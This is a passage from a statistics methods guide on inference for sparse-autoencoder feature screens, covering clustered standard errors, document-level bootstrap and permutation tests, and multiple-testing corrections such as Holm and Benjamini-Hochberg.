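where CV is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean. It is the average length of the document that a randomly chosen token comes from. If the 200 documents average 500 tokens with a standard deviation of 500, then m̃ is 1,000 and the design effect is about 21 instead of 11. In one of Noonan's simulations, with clusters of between 1 and 16 observations, the plain mean gave a standard deviation 29 per cent too small, but the size-biased mean was almost exactly right.

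The clustered formula adjusts for unequal document lengths, but it becomes unreliable if a few documents contain most of the tokens. MacKinnon and colleagues cite simulations in which half the sample belonged to one cluster. As the total number of clusters rose to 201, the share of true null hypotheses rejected by a nominal 5 per cent test approached 50 per cent. In *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data*, Chiang, Sasaki and Wang (2023) report that 77 per cent of empirical articles in two leading economics journals in 2020 and 2021 failed a condition that the usual method needs when clusters can be very large. They propose reweighting clusters by size. Interpretability researchers can usually take the same number of tokens from every document instead, which is simpler.

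Unequal lengths also create a choice of estimand. The token-weighted mean counts every token equally and describes a typical token of the corpus, but the document-weighted mean counts every document equally and describes a typical document. In a large sample they differ by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(m_d,\ \bar y_d)}{\bar m}$$

where ȳ_d is the mean activation in document d. The two agree if length is unrelated to activation, but a feature that is more active in long reviews has a higher token-weighted mean. Nadaf's row-level and cluster-level estimates differed in the same way. Noonan found a similar shift in a dataset of 25,028 partial solutions to 500 questions, where the share of scores below a fixed cutoff was 0.891 with equal weight per partial solution and 0.841 with equal weight per question. No standard error covers that gap, so the researcher has to choose the weighting that fits the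 claim.

### Document averages and mixed models

When all documents have the same length, averaging loses nothing. A document's total deviation is m(ȳ_d − ȳ), so the clustered standard error of the mean becomes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sqrt{\sum_d(\bar y_d-\bar y)^2}$$

which is the ordinary standard error of G document averages, except that the ordinary formula has G(G − 1) where this one has G². For a sentiment screen, an analyst can therefore reduce each document to one average per feature and run a two-sample t-test on the 200 averages. With unequal lengths, the same test estimates the document-weighted difference.

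Averaging within documents also allows comparisons between types of tokens, such as digits and non-digits. The analyst computes the difference between the two averages in each document, then tests whether the mean of these differences is zero. Documents without digits drop out, and documents with only one or two digits give very noisy differences that count as much as the others.

A mixed model describes the dependence explicitly. The simplest version for a token t in document d is

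$$y_{dt} = \mu + \beta x_{dt} + a_d + e_{dt}$$

where a_d is a random shift shared by all the document's tokens and e_dt is independent variation. If their variances are σ_a² and σ_e², the intraclass correlation is σ_a²/(σ_a² + σ_e²). To estimate a mean, the model gives each document a weight proportional to

$$\frac{m_d}{1 + (m_d-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.02, a document of 5,000 tokens gets only about twice the weight of one with 50. This weighting is the most precise if the model is right. But if length is related to activation, the result is neither the token-weighted nor the document-weighted mean, and it is hard to say which population it describes.

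Mixed models are useful when the variation between documents or words is itself of interest. They can include a separate slope for each document, which measures how much a contrast varies across documents, or separate random shifts for documents and words. But the simplest mixed model, with one random shift per document, makes every pair of tokens in a document equally correlated, which is implausible for text. Standard fitting methods also assume normal errors, which describe SAE activations poorly because most are zero. MacKinnon and colleagues consider the equal-correlation model almost certainly too simple even for economic data and prefer ordinary regression with clustered standard errors. For a screen of thousands of features, document averages need much less computation and weaker assumptions than mixed models.

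Yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a feature is active or an answer is harmful, need some care. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers test prompts generated from templates, where 25 prompts per template and an assumed ρ of 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4. An exact binomial interval requires a whole number of independent trials, so it is unsuitable for the reduced sample size. Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the underlying rate varies between clusters, or generalised estimating equations, a regression method that allows for correlated outcomes.

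### Clustering by document and by word

Some features respond to particular words, so their activations are alike wherever the word appears. Two tokens of "not" in different documents may then have more in common than two neighbouring tokens. Two-way clustering allows for dependence along both dimensions. It computes the clustered variance three times and combines the results:

$$\hat V = \hat V_{\text{document}} + \hat V_{\text{word}} - \hat V_{\text{document and word}}$$

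The subtracted term groups tokens that share both a document and a word, and corrects for the first two terms counting these pairs twice. Using that grouping alone would be a serious error, because it treats different words in the same document as independent. The combined estimate is occasionally negative. Omitting the subtracted term avoids this, and MacKinnon and colleagues note that the result is still valid in large samples under some assumptions.

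Documents drawn independently from a corpus are independent even though they share words such as "the", so clustering by document is sufficient for a claim about more documents from that corpus. The two-way formula is necessary when the words are also a sample from a larger set, the situation behind Clark's complaint about psychology experiments. An example is a set of prompts that combines 10 sentence templates with 50 verbs to support a claim about other templates and verbs. The two-way variance then reflects having only 10 templates, however many prompts the researcher generates.

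### Too few documents

Clustered standard errors are reliable only with enough clusters, and in small samples they are usually too small. In a screen with only G₁ positive documents, this happens because the estimated mean for the positive class is calculated from those documents and so lies closer to them than the true mean does. For documents of equal length, the clustered formula gives on average (G₁ − 1)/G₁ of the correct variance for that class. The estimated variance is therefore on average 20 per cent too small with five positive documents and 50 per cent too small with two. With one positive document, the residuals in that class sum to zero, so the formula assigns the class no uncertainty. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that the standard error can then be too small by a factor of five or more.

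The usual software correction is based on the total number of clusters. For 200 documents, it multiplies the variance by about 200/199, which is too small a change to help a screen with three positive documents. MacKinnon and colleagues reject the common advice that 50 clusters are enough, because 20 may be enough in favourable cases and even 200 may be too few in unfavourable ones.

Pesaran and Xie (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections*, ran simulations where the null hypothesis was true, so a 5 per cent test should reject 5 per cent of the time. With 50 clusters, the usual clustered test rejected between 5 and 7 per cent of the time when the clusters were equal in size, and up to 11 per cent when their sizes were very unequal.

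They also simulated before-and-after studies in which a few clusters received a treatment. With 10 clusters, 2 of them treated, the test rejected the null hypothesis 20 per cent of the time when the treatment's effect varied moderately and 35 per cent when it varied widely. With 4 treated clusters and moderate variation, adding 10 untreated clusters to the original 10 raised the rejection rate from 9 to 12 per cent. A study that compares four deceptive answers with thousands of honest ones has a similar problem.

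A partial remedy is the jackknife, which leaves out one document at a time and measures how much the estimate moves:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}_{\text{jack}} = \frac{G-1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\bigl(\hat\beta_{(-g)}-\hat\beta\bigr)^2$$

Here β̂₍₋g₎ is the estimate without document g. In the simulations with 50 unequal clusters, the jackknife reduced the worst rejection rate from 11 to 7 per cent, and Pesaran and Xie's bias correction reduced it to 6. The wild cluster bootstrap, a resampling method, did slightly better than both. The leave-one-out estimates also show whether a finding depends on a single document.

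A simple comparison of two classes of documents can use Welch's t-test on the document averages, which estimates each class's variance separately with the correct divisor and widens the interval when a class is small. If the smaller class has five documents and contributes nearly all the uncertainty, the estimate must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, rather than 1.96. The averages should still be roughly normal, which is doubtful for a sparse feature active in only a few documents. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against relying on the normal approximation in small language-model tests, partly because such tests seldom contain many independent observations.

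Correcting the standard errors cannot make up for having too few documents. In Pesaran and Xie's before-and-after studies, none of the tests could reliably detect a real effect when the treatment's effect varied widely.

### Measured design effects

In published measurements on text, the effect of clustering on standard errors ranges from almost none to very large. Miller computed clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, where several questions refer to one passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, a design effect of about 9.3. On RACE-H, also a reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. On MGSM, which has ten versions of each mathematics problem in different languages, the ratio was 1.88, which implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.28.

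Noonan's study has the most detailed measurement on ordinary documents. It uses CoNLL-2003, a collection of news stories for testing software that finds names in text. Noonan gave each of 14,041 sentences from 946 documents a nonconformity score, which measures how poorly the correct labels fit a model's predictions. Noonan then examined how precisely a sample of sentences can estimate the cutoff below which a chosen share of all the scores fall. That precision depends on whether the scores of sentences from the same document tend to fall on the same side of the cutoff.

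At the median this correlation was 0.135. The documents average 14.84 sentences, but their size-biased mean is 26.37, so the design effect is 1 + 25.37 × 0.135 ≈ 4.42. The plain average would have given only 2.9. At the 95th percentile the correlation was 0.027 and the design effect 1.69. Noonan checked these figures by drawing 4,000 samples, each made up of whole documents totaling about 1,000 sentences. The results varied as much as if each sample had contained 217 independent sentences at the median and 621 at the 95th percentile.

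The partial solutions gave the largest design effect. At a cutoff near the 89th percentile, the formula predicts 30.8, but resampling whole questions gave about 20. The formula assumes that a cluster's size is unrelated to its scores, but in these data, questions with more partial solutions tended to have lower scores.

| Data | Observation | Cluster | Quantity | Design effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
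| RACE-H | Question | Passage | Mean score | 1.2 | Miller |
| MGSM | Problem in one language | Problem in all languages | Mean score | 3.5 | Miller |
| DROP | Question | Passage | Mean score | 9.3 | Miller |
| CoNLL-2003 | Sentence | Document | Share below the 95th percentile | 1.7 | Noonan |
| CoNLL-2003 | Sentence | Document | Share below the median | 4.4 | Noonan |
| Partial solutions | Partial solution | Question | Share below a cutoff near the 89th percentile | About 20 | Noonan |

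Design effects vary between statistics computed on the same dataset, so a value estimated for one statistic can't be assumed to hold for another. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, Noonan found that the intraclass correlation within paragraphs was almost exactly zero for a model's scores but 0.064 for whether a score exceeded the 90th percentile. Similarly, an SAE feature's mean activation and the share of tokens on which it is active may have quite different design effects.

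There appear to be no published intraclass correlations or design effects for SAE activations, so the 0.02 in the worked case is an assumption. The CoNLL-2003 values cannot replace it because they describe a model's errors on sentences, not activations on tokens.

Related work gives reasons to expect dependence. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the signal along a feature's direction persists in the model's activations after the token on which the feature was active. Information from earlier feature activations also improved the reconstruction of later tokens, but not after training on shuffled activations. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that the standard SAE training objective treats tokens as independent, even though they are not. Neither result gives a value for ρ, which probably differs greatly between features. A feature for legal language is likely to be active throughout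 a contract, while the activity of a feature for commas may vary little between documents.

Estimating ρ takes little extra work. A program that already records activations can add them up by document and report the ratio of clustered to naive variance for every feature. Subtracting 1 from that ratio and dividing the result by m̃ − 1 gives an estimate of ρ.

The analyst should first subtract the mean of each class, because a real difference between positive and negative documents also makes tokens within a document look alike. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes the same problem in a study of repeated judgments by language models. Two models seemed to have much higher correlation within items than the others, but the difference disappeared when the researchers analysed items with correct and incorrect answers separately.

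## Bootstrap and permutation tests that resample whole documents

The clustered formulas cover means and regression coefficients, while resampling methods replace the formula with computation and work for almost any statistic. The bootstrap draws thousands of artificial samples from the data and recomputes the result on each to estimate how much it would vary. A permutation test shuffles the labels many times to find what results chance alone would produce. If the document is the independent unit, the bootstrap has to draw whole documents, and the permutation test has to keep each document's tokens together when it shuffles the labels.

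### The cluster bootstrap

For a study with G documents, the cluster bootstrap has four steps:

1. Draw G documents at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep every token of every drawn document, and count a document twice if it came up twice.
3. Recompute the whole statistic on the new sample, including any normalisation or selection step.
4. Repeat thousands of times and form an interval from the spread of the results.

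If the study fixed the numbers of positive and negative documents in advance, the analyst should draw separately within each class.

Resampling individual tokens instead of whole documents reproduces the naive standard error, because it treats tokens as independent. In the earlier example of 200 documents with 500 tokens each, the resulting interval would be about 3.3 times too narrow, and more bootstrap draws would not widen it. Resampling documents and then tokens within each one causes a smaller error in the opposite direction. Document averages already include token-level noise, so the second step counts it twice and makes the variance about 9 per cent too large in this example.

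Drawing 200 documents with replacement from a set of 200 gives about 127 different ones. If the statistic involves training a probe, copies of one document can land in both the training and the test set. Assigning the original documents to folds first prevents this by keeping all copies together.

Resampling documents does not require running the language model again. For averages, one can store each feature's total in each document and reweight those totals on each draw. Ten thousand draws for 200 documents and 32,768 features take about 66 billion multiplications, which a GPU can do in seconds. Using the same draws for every feature also preserves the correlations between features, which some corrections for multiple testing use.

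### Ratios, ranks and paired comparisons

A circuit's faithfulness is a ratio of differences between averages, all measured on the same prompts. The errors in the numerator and denominator are therefore correlated, and a formula for the ratio's uncertainty has to account for that. The bootstrap does so automatically because it recomputes every average from the same resampled prompts in each draw.

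*Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* (Xiang, 2026) used it for a ratio of this kind. The study trained small language models that receive each token's paragraph number as a separate input, then added fake paragraph boundaries without changing the text. The ratio compares the resulting change in attention with the average effect of a real boundary, so a value of 1 means the two are equal. Each of 4,000 draws resampled documents and recomputed the effect and both baselines. For source code, the interval was 1.31 to 1.80, so the fake boundaries had a stronger effect than the average real one.

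The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive token has a higher activation than a randomly chosen negative one. Each token takes part in thousands of these comparisons, which complicates the standard error formula even before accounting for clustering. Rank correlations have a similar difficulty. With the bootstrap, the analyst only needs code that computes the statistic on one sample.

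In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied a few extremely large activations that can account for most of a layer's variance, nearly all of it along one direction. They took 65,535 activations of Pythia-1.4B from 87 articles and drew 200 bootstrap samples of articles. The rank correlation between a token's frequency and the size of its activation along that direction had an interval of 0.532 to 0.553. If the tokens had been independent, the interval would have been roughly half as wide.

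With only 200 draws, the lower end of a 95% interval is about the fifth-smallest result, whose true percentile may be anywhere from the 1st to the 5th. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, recommends 10,000 draws for routine use. A 95% chance of estimating a one-sided p-value of 0.025 to within 10% of its true value requires about 15,000. Bradley Efron, who invented the bootstrap, earlier advised 200 draws for a standard error and 1,000 for an interval, but Hesterberg points out that computers were much slower then.

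To compare two conditions, the analyst should use the same resampled documents for both, so that differences between documents cancel. Xiang did this with 2,000 draws to compare models trained on real paragraph numbers with models trained on random ones. The attention effect was clearly stronger with real paragraph numbers in 60 Wikipedia documents (interval for the difference −0.34 to −0.17), but not in 100 web documents (−0.06 to 0.09). The analysis pooled three training seeds per corpus without resampling them, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs.

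Pairing can matter more than the choice between a bootstrap and a model. Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, tested whether a search system finds passages more easily when each passage begins with its section headings. As a placebo, they used headings from other documents. Their data were 951 queries about 184 Wikipedia articles and 4,303 questions about 1,508 research papers, and they resampled whole documents 10,000 times.

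Real headings beat the placebo by 0.0099 on the Wikipedia queries, with a bootstrap interval of 0.0024 to 0.0173. A mixed model gave a p-value of 0.487 for the same comparison. It included a random intercept for each article but none for each query, so the large differences between queries counted as noise even though every query appeared in both conditions. Kuehlkamp and colleagues had planned the mixed model as a secondary check and rightly prefer the bootstrap here.

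The resampled unit still has to match the level at which the claim generalizes. In a test of edits to subject-verb agreement, Delisle and Tan resampled up to 4,096 prompts within each group of sentence templates, so their intervals do not account for variation across new templates.

### Percentile and studentised intervals

A percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the bootstrap results. It is useful for ratios because it gives the same answer on any scale. In an example from Hesterberg, 55 of 3,338 people with high blood pressure developed cardiovascular disease, against 21 of 2,676 with low blood pressure. The percentile interval for the ratio of the two rates is 1.31 to 3.70. An interval of plus or minus 1.96 bootstrap standard errors is 0.89 to 3.31, which includes 1, meaning equal rates. The same method applied to the logarithm of the ratio excludes equal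 rates, so with standard-error intervals an analyst could choose the scale that gives the preferred answer.

Percentile intervals are too narrow when there are few documents. Each end of a 95% interval should miss the true value 2.5% of the time. For the mean of symmetric data, Hesterberg calculates that each end misses 7.7% of the time with 5 observations, 4.8% with 10 and 3.0% with 40.

These intervals also handle bias badly. If a statistic tends to come out too low, the bootstrap results fall below an estimate that is already too low, so the interval includes the bias twice. An experiment by Delisle and Tan appears to show this. They trained ten SAEs on GPT-2 with different random seeds, ranked each SAE's features by how much damage ablating them caused, and counted how many top features had a close match in another SAE. Each of 2,000 draws resampled the seeds and 30 articles, with the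 same articles for every seed. Of the top 50 features, 5.5 per cent had a match, with an interval of 5.0 to 8.1 per cent.

For SAEs with a different starting point, 65.0 per cent of the top 100 had a match, but the interval was 56.5 to 64.2, which excludes the estimate. This is probably because each draw contains fewer distinct articles, which makes the ranking noisier. More ordinary features then enter the top 100 and lower the match rate, since only about 36 per cent of all features in these SAEs have a match. Researchers who bootstrap a top-ranked list should check for this problem by looking for a large gap between the average of the draws and the original estimate.

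The studentised interval, or bootstrap t, corrects for skewed data. On each draw b, the analyst computes a clustered standard error s*_b as well as the estimate, and records

$$t^*_b = \frac{\hat\beta^*_b - \hat\beta}{s^*_b}$$

The numerator subtracts the original estimate β̂, because β̂ is the true value in the artificial population from which the draws come. If c*₀.₀₂₅ and c*₀.₉₇₅ are percentiles of these t-values and s is the original standard error, the interval is

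$$\bigl[\hat\beta - s\,c^*_{0.975},\ \ \hat\beta - s\,c^*_{0.025}\bigr]$$

SAE activations usually have a long right tail. A sample that misses the tail has a low mean and a small standard error, so a good interval has to extend further above the mean than below it. The studentised interval does this, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/G, compared with 1/√G for percentile and ordinary t intervals. Hesterberg finds that even for an exponential distribution, which is only moderately skewed, an ordinary t interval needs about 5,000 independent observations before the error rate at each end is within 10% of the intended rate.

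### The wild cluster bootstrap

When the cluster bootstrap draws documents of unequal length, the number of tokens changes from one resample to the next, and a few long documents may appear three times or not at all. The wild cluster bootstrap avoids this by keeping every document and changing the signs of its residuals.

The analyst first fits the regression with the null hypothesis imposed. In a simple sentiment comparison, this means fitting one mean to all the reviews. Each artificial dataset then has the activations

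$$y^*_{dt} = \tilde y_{dt} + v_d\,\tilde u_{dt}$$

where ỹ is the fitted value, ũ is the residual and v_d is +1 or −1 with equal probability. All tokens of a document share one v_d, so their dependence survives. The analyst computes a clustered t-statistic on each dataset, and the p-value is the share of datasets with a larger absolute t than the original.

The method applies to linear regression and works best when residuals are about as likely to be positive as negative. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend using it almost routinely for such regressions and find it generally more accurate than drawing clusters with replacement.

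When one class has very few documents, clustered t-tests give too many false positives, whereas the wild bootstrap usually gives too few and can miss real effects. With a single positive document, the wild bootstrap may almost never reject the null hypothesis. A warning sign is that a histogram of the bootstrap t-values often has two peaks in this situation. A small total number of documents also limits the method, because five documents allow only 2⁵ = 32 sign patterns. Drawing v_d from a distribution with six values raises this to 6⁵ = 7,776 patterns.

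### A few very long texts

If a study covers only three novels, resampling whole novels is not useful because it can produce only ten different bootstrap samples. The analyst can instead cut each novel into contiguous blocks of, say, 2,000 tokens, draw blocks with replacement until the sample is as long as the original, and recompute the statistic.

Block resampling assumes that dependence fades well within the length of a block and that the text is statistically similar throughout. To test the first assumption, the analyst can double the block length and check whether the standard error still grows. If the model processed the novel in separate windows, blocks should begin and end at window boundaries, because attention mixes information within each window. The interval applies to more text from these novels and does not support claims about other novels.

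The term "block bootstrap" can be ambiguous in a methods section. MacKinnon and colleagues list it as another name for the cluster bootstrap, so a paper that uses the term should state what the blocks were.

### Shuffling labels between documents

A permutation test needs no standard error. For a sentiment screen, the analyst computes a statistic T, such as the difference in mean activation between positive and negative reviews. The next step is to shuffle the sentiment labels among the reviews and recompute the statistic, B times in all. The one-sided p-value is

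$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^*_b \ge T\}}{B+1}$$

where the added 1 counts the actual labelling as one of the possible arrangements.

The test is valid if the documents are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, which means that swapping their labels would not change the probability of the data. Random assignment guarantees this if the treatment has no effect on any document. Sentiment is not randomly assigned to film reviews, so a screen that compares positive and negative reviews has to assume that both have the same distribution of activations under the null. The assumption fails if positive reviews are longer or come from another website, and the test may then reject even when the means are equal.

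MacKinnon and colleagues warn that, contrary to common belief, these tests are not always exact. They report that shuffling works poorly when the treated clusters are unusually large or small, though it typically works better with a t-statistic than with a raw difference. Shuffling only among reviews of similar length from the same website is another partial remedy.

A permutation test has to shuffle labels at the level at which they vary. If a researcher wrote ten prompt templates, five deceptive and five honest, the shuffle should reassign the labels of whole templates. In a sentiment screen, where each review has a single label, shuffling token labels makes every review about half positive and half negative, so whatever makes its activations high or low cancels out. The shuffled differences vary as little as if the tokens were independent, which makes the real difference look extreme.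 The test is no better than the naive one, which rejects about 55 per cent of true null hypotheses in the 200-document example.

When labels are correctly shuffled by whole document, a small study can provide only limited evidence. Two positive and two negative documents allow only six arrangements of the labels, so the one-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.17, however many tokens the documents contain. A two-sided test needs at least four documents per class to reach 0.05.

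The permutation test is especially useful for skewed data and classes of unequal size. Hesterberg describes a dispute over whether Verizon, a telephone company, repaired its competitors' lines more slowly than its own. One comparison had 23 repairs for competitors' customers and 1,664 for Verizon's, and the regulator tested at the 1 per cent level. An ordinary t-test that assumes equal variances gave p = 0.0045, but the permutation test gave 0.017 and Welch's t-test gave 0.030. The t-test's approximation is poor here because repair times have a long right tail and the groups differ so much in size.

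### Flipping the signs of differences

In an ablation experiment, the analyst runs the model on each document with and without the ablation and averages the change in loss over the document's tokens. The analyst then repeatedly flips the signs of these document averages at random and recomputes the overall mean. The p-value is the share of sign patterns that give a mean at least as far from zero as the real one. The same procedure works for labels that vary within a document, such as whether a token is a digit, using each document's difference between digits and other tokens instead of its change in loss.

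Sign-flipping assumes that, under the null hypothesis, each document's difference is equally likely to be positive or negative by the same amount. If an ablation slightly improves performance on most documents but badly hurts it on a few, the differences are skewed, and the test can be inaccurate when used to test whether their mean is zero.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a software library for comparing language models that includes this sign-flip test. It uses all the sign patterns for up to 12 items (4,096 patterns) and a random sample of them for more. The library flips each item's sign separately, so a researcher with many tokens or questions per document has to average them within each document first.

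The number of units again limits how small the p-value can be. With five documents, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.063, and getting below 0.05 takes at least six. Xiang makes the same point about three training seeds, where even perfect agreement gives a two-sided p-value of 0.25. For this reason, Xiang describes comparisons between seeds as directional evidence.

A permutation test that uses B random shuffles also cannot give a p-value below 1/(B + 1). Reaching the Bonferroni threshold for 32,768 features therefore takes at least 655,359 shuffles.

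### Features active in a few documents

Many SAE features are active in only a few documents of any sample. Take a feature that is active in 3 of 200. The probability that a bootstrap sample contains none of the three is

$$\left(1 - \frac{3}{200}\right)^{200} \approx 0.049$$

About 5 per cent of draws, then, contain no document in which the feature is active. The percentile interval for the share of documents in which it is active runs from 0 to 3.5 per cent. Zero is impossible, since the feature was active in three documents, and the upper end is too low compared with an exact binomial interval, which runs from 0.3 to 4.3 per cent. The studentised interval has no upper limit, because a draw without active documents has a standard error of zero and an infinite t-value.

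The problem is worse when the analyst compares classes. Suppose 100 of the 200 documents are positive and a feature is active in four documents, all positive. A bootstrap that draws 100 documents from each class never produces a negative difference, and only 1.7% of draws produce a difference of zero. The 95% percentile interval therefore excludes zero, and the feature looks like a discovery.

If the labels were unrelated to the feature, all four active documents would still fall in the same class about 12 per cent of the time, which is the p-value the permutation test gives. The bootstrap would thus produce false positives at more than twice the intended rate for features active in four documents. In a balanced sample, the permutation test cannot give a p-value of 0.05 or lower unless the feature is active in at least six documents.

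Adding documents in which the feature is inactive has almost no effect on the chance that a bootstrap sample misses every active document. With 3 active documents out of 20,000, that chance is still about 5 per cent. The analyst can collect more text of the kind in which the feature is active or, before looking at the labels, set a minimum number of active documents.

Any statistic that depends on a few observations has a similar weakness. The extreme case is a feature's largest activation in the corpus, which people often inspect when naming the feature. About 63 per cent of bootstrap samples include the document with that activation, so most samples have the same maximum. Hesterberg notes that the bootstrap fails altogether for a maximum.

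### Choosing a method

For a screen of a few hundred documents with one label each, a permutation test on document averages is a good default for p-values. A studentised cluster bootstrap is a good default for intervals for features that are active in many documents. For means and regressions in large samples, clustered formulas require the least computation. All the methods below except block resampling assume that documents are independent.

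| Method | Further assumptions | Cost | With few documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered formula | Estimate is nearly normal; no document dominates | One calculation | Too many false positives |
| Percentile bootstrap | Sample resembles the population; little bias | Thousands of recomputations | Intervals too narrow |
| Studentised bootstrap | As for percentile, with a usable standard error in every draw | Thousands of recomputations, each with a standard error | Handles skew better, but can be unstable |
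| Wild cluster bootstrap | Linear regression; roughly symmetric residuals | Low after the first fit | Often accurate, but misses effects if one class is tiny |
| Label permutation | Documents exchangeable between classes under the null | Thousands of recomputations | Accurate if exchangeable, but p-values have a floor |
| Sign-flipping | Differences symmetric around zero under the null | Low | Needs at least six documents to reach 0.05 |
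| Block resampling | Dependence fades within a block; text is similar throughout | Thousands of recomputations | Works with one long text, for claims about that text |

When the choice of method is unclear, running two or three takes little compute. MacKinnon and colleagues regard close agreement between the wild bootstrap and the clustered formula as a sign that small-sample problems are mild. Sharp disagreement usually comes from one or two very large documents or a class with only a few members, and the analyst should look for these before reporting either p-value.

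## Controlling errors across thousands of features

A permutation test or a clustered standard error gives a valid p-value for one feature. Screening a large SAE with 32,768 features produces a p-value for each, so the analyst needs a rule for deciding which features to report. The right rule depends on how much harm a false positive would do.

### Three error rates

Let R be the number of null hypotheses the analyst rejects and V the number of those that are actually true. The three common error rates are

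$$\mathrm{FWER} = P(V \ge 1), \qquad k\text{-}\mathrm{FWER} = P(V \ge k), \qquad \mathrm{FDR} = \mathrm{E}\!\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

If a method controls the familywise error rate (FWER) at 0.05, at least 95 per cent of screens list no false features. Controlling the k-FWER at the same level with k = 5 allows up to four false features in those screens. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average share of listed features that are false, so a list of 200 features at an FDR of 0.05 contains about ten false ones on average, and a particular list may contain many more. If no SAE feature is related to the label, every rejection is false and the FDR equals the FWER.

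Suppose a company wants to monitor a model for deception with one feature that it found in a screen. The safety claim fails if that feature is a false positive, so the FWER is the right rate to control. If the researchers had named the feature before seeing the data, they would have run only one test and needed no correction. When the screen produces a shortlist for follow-up, each false positive wastes an experiment. The team can control the k-FWER if it can tolerate a fixed number of wasted experiments, or the FDR if it can tolerate a fixed share. A descriptive catalogue can also use the FDR because its readers care about the list as a whole.

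Controlling the FDR for a list of features does not control it for a subset that a reader selects from that list. The ten most surprising features in a catalogue of 200, for example, may be mostly false discoveries. *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) describes methods that give a lower bound on the number of real effects in every possible subset simultaneously, so readers can choose a subset after seeing the results.

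### Bonferroni and Holm

With m tests, the Bonferroni cutoff for a p-value is α/m. Each true null passes with probability at most α/m and there are at most m of them, so the chance that at least one passes is at most α, however the features are correlated. For 32,768 features and α = 0.05, the cutoff is 0.0000015, or 4.81 standard errors from zero.

Holm's method also controls the FWER under any dependence, and it never rejects less than Bonferroni:

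1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold and reject only the hypotheses before it.

To see why this works, suppose m₀ of the nulls are true. When the method reaches the first true null, it has rejected only false nulls, so at least m₀ hypotheses remain and the threshold is at most α/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ true nulls has a p-value that small is at most α.

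The improvement is tiny when m is large. After 500 rejections among 32,768 features, Holm's threshold is only 1.5 per cent higher than Bonferroni's.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) examines why GPT-2 small, an early language model, sometimes fails to correctly complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model failed on 61 of 300 prompts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested 24,576 SAE features for a difference between failures and successes, and 146 were significant after Holm correction. They preferred Holm to FDR control because they planned to interpret each significant feature by hand.

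The top feature had a label about cryptographic keys, and it barely activated unless the object in the sentence was "the keys". The model failed 42 of the 45 prompts with that object but only 19 of the other 255. Ablating the feature did not help, as the number of correct answers on the 45 prompts fell from three to two.

Testing many features does not explain the association, but the prompts used only eight different objects. For a claim about what causes failure across objects, the object is the independent unit. A permutation test that shuffled whole objects could not give a p-value below 1/8 to a feature active on only one of them. Holm's correction, like Bonferroni's, adjusts for the number of tests but does not fix p-values computed with the wrong independent unit.

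### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) controls the FDR at a chosen level q:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank i with iq/m.
3. Find the largest rank whose p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Reject the hypothesis at that rank and all those with smaller p-values.

Here are ten invented p-values with q = α = 0.05. The last column is for the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, a stricter version of BH.

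| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | BH threshold | Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.0110 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.0210 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.0230 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.0410 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.1200 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.3400 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
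| 9 | 0.5800 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.8100 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |

BH rejects the first five hypotheses. It rejects the fourth, even though the fourth p-value is above its threshold, because the fifth p-value is below its threshold. Without a correction, six hypotheses would be rejected. Holm rejects two, while Bonferroni and Benjamini-Yekutieli reject one each.

BH estimates how many false rejections a cutoff would produce. Ten true nulls would yield about 10 × 0.023 = 0.23 p-values at or below 0.023, and the data contain five. The estimated share of false rejections is 0.23/5 = 0.046, within the permitted 0.05.

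The cutoff therefore becomes more lenient as a screen finds more features. In the earlier example of an SAE with 500 features that really track sentiment, testing at 0.05 without a correction produced 1,613 false positives. If BH also found all 500, it would produce about 26.

In a typical use of BH, *VFUSE* (2026), a study of models that design proteins, tested all 12,288 features of an SAE for an association with virulence and reported those that passed at q = 0.05. Its best probe scored an AUC of 0.877 on a random split of the proteins but 0.817 when the split kept related proteins together, which suggests that proteins from one family are not independent. If the feature tests treated them as independent, the p-values used in BH may have been too small.

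### Correlated and mutually exclusive features

If the tests are independent, the FDR of BH is exactly q times the share of nulls that are true. As *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) explains, the same figure is an upper bound under a condition called positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). PRDS requires that, for every true null i and every set D of p-value lists that stays in D when any p-value increases,

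$$P\bigl((p_1,\dots,p_m)\in D \mid p_i = x\bigr)\ \text{does not decrease as } x \text{ increases}$$

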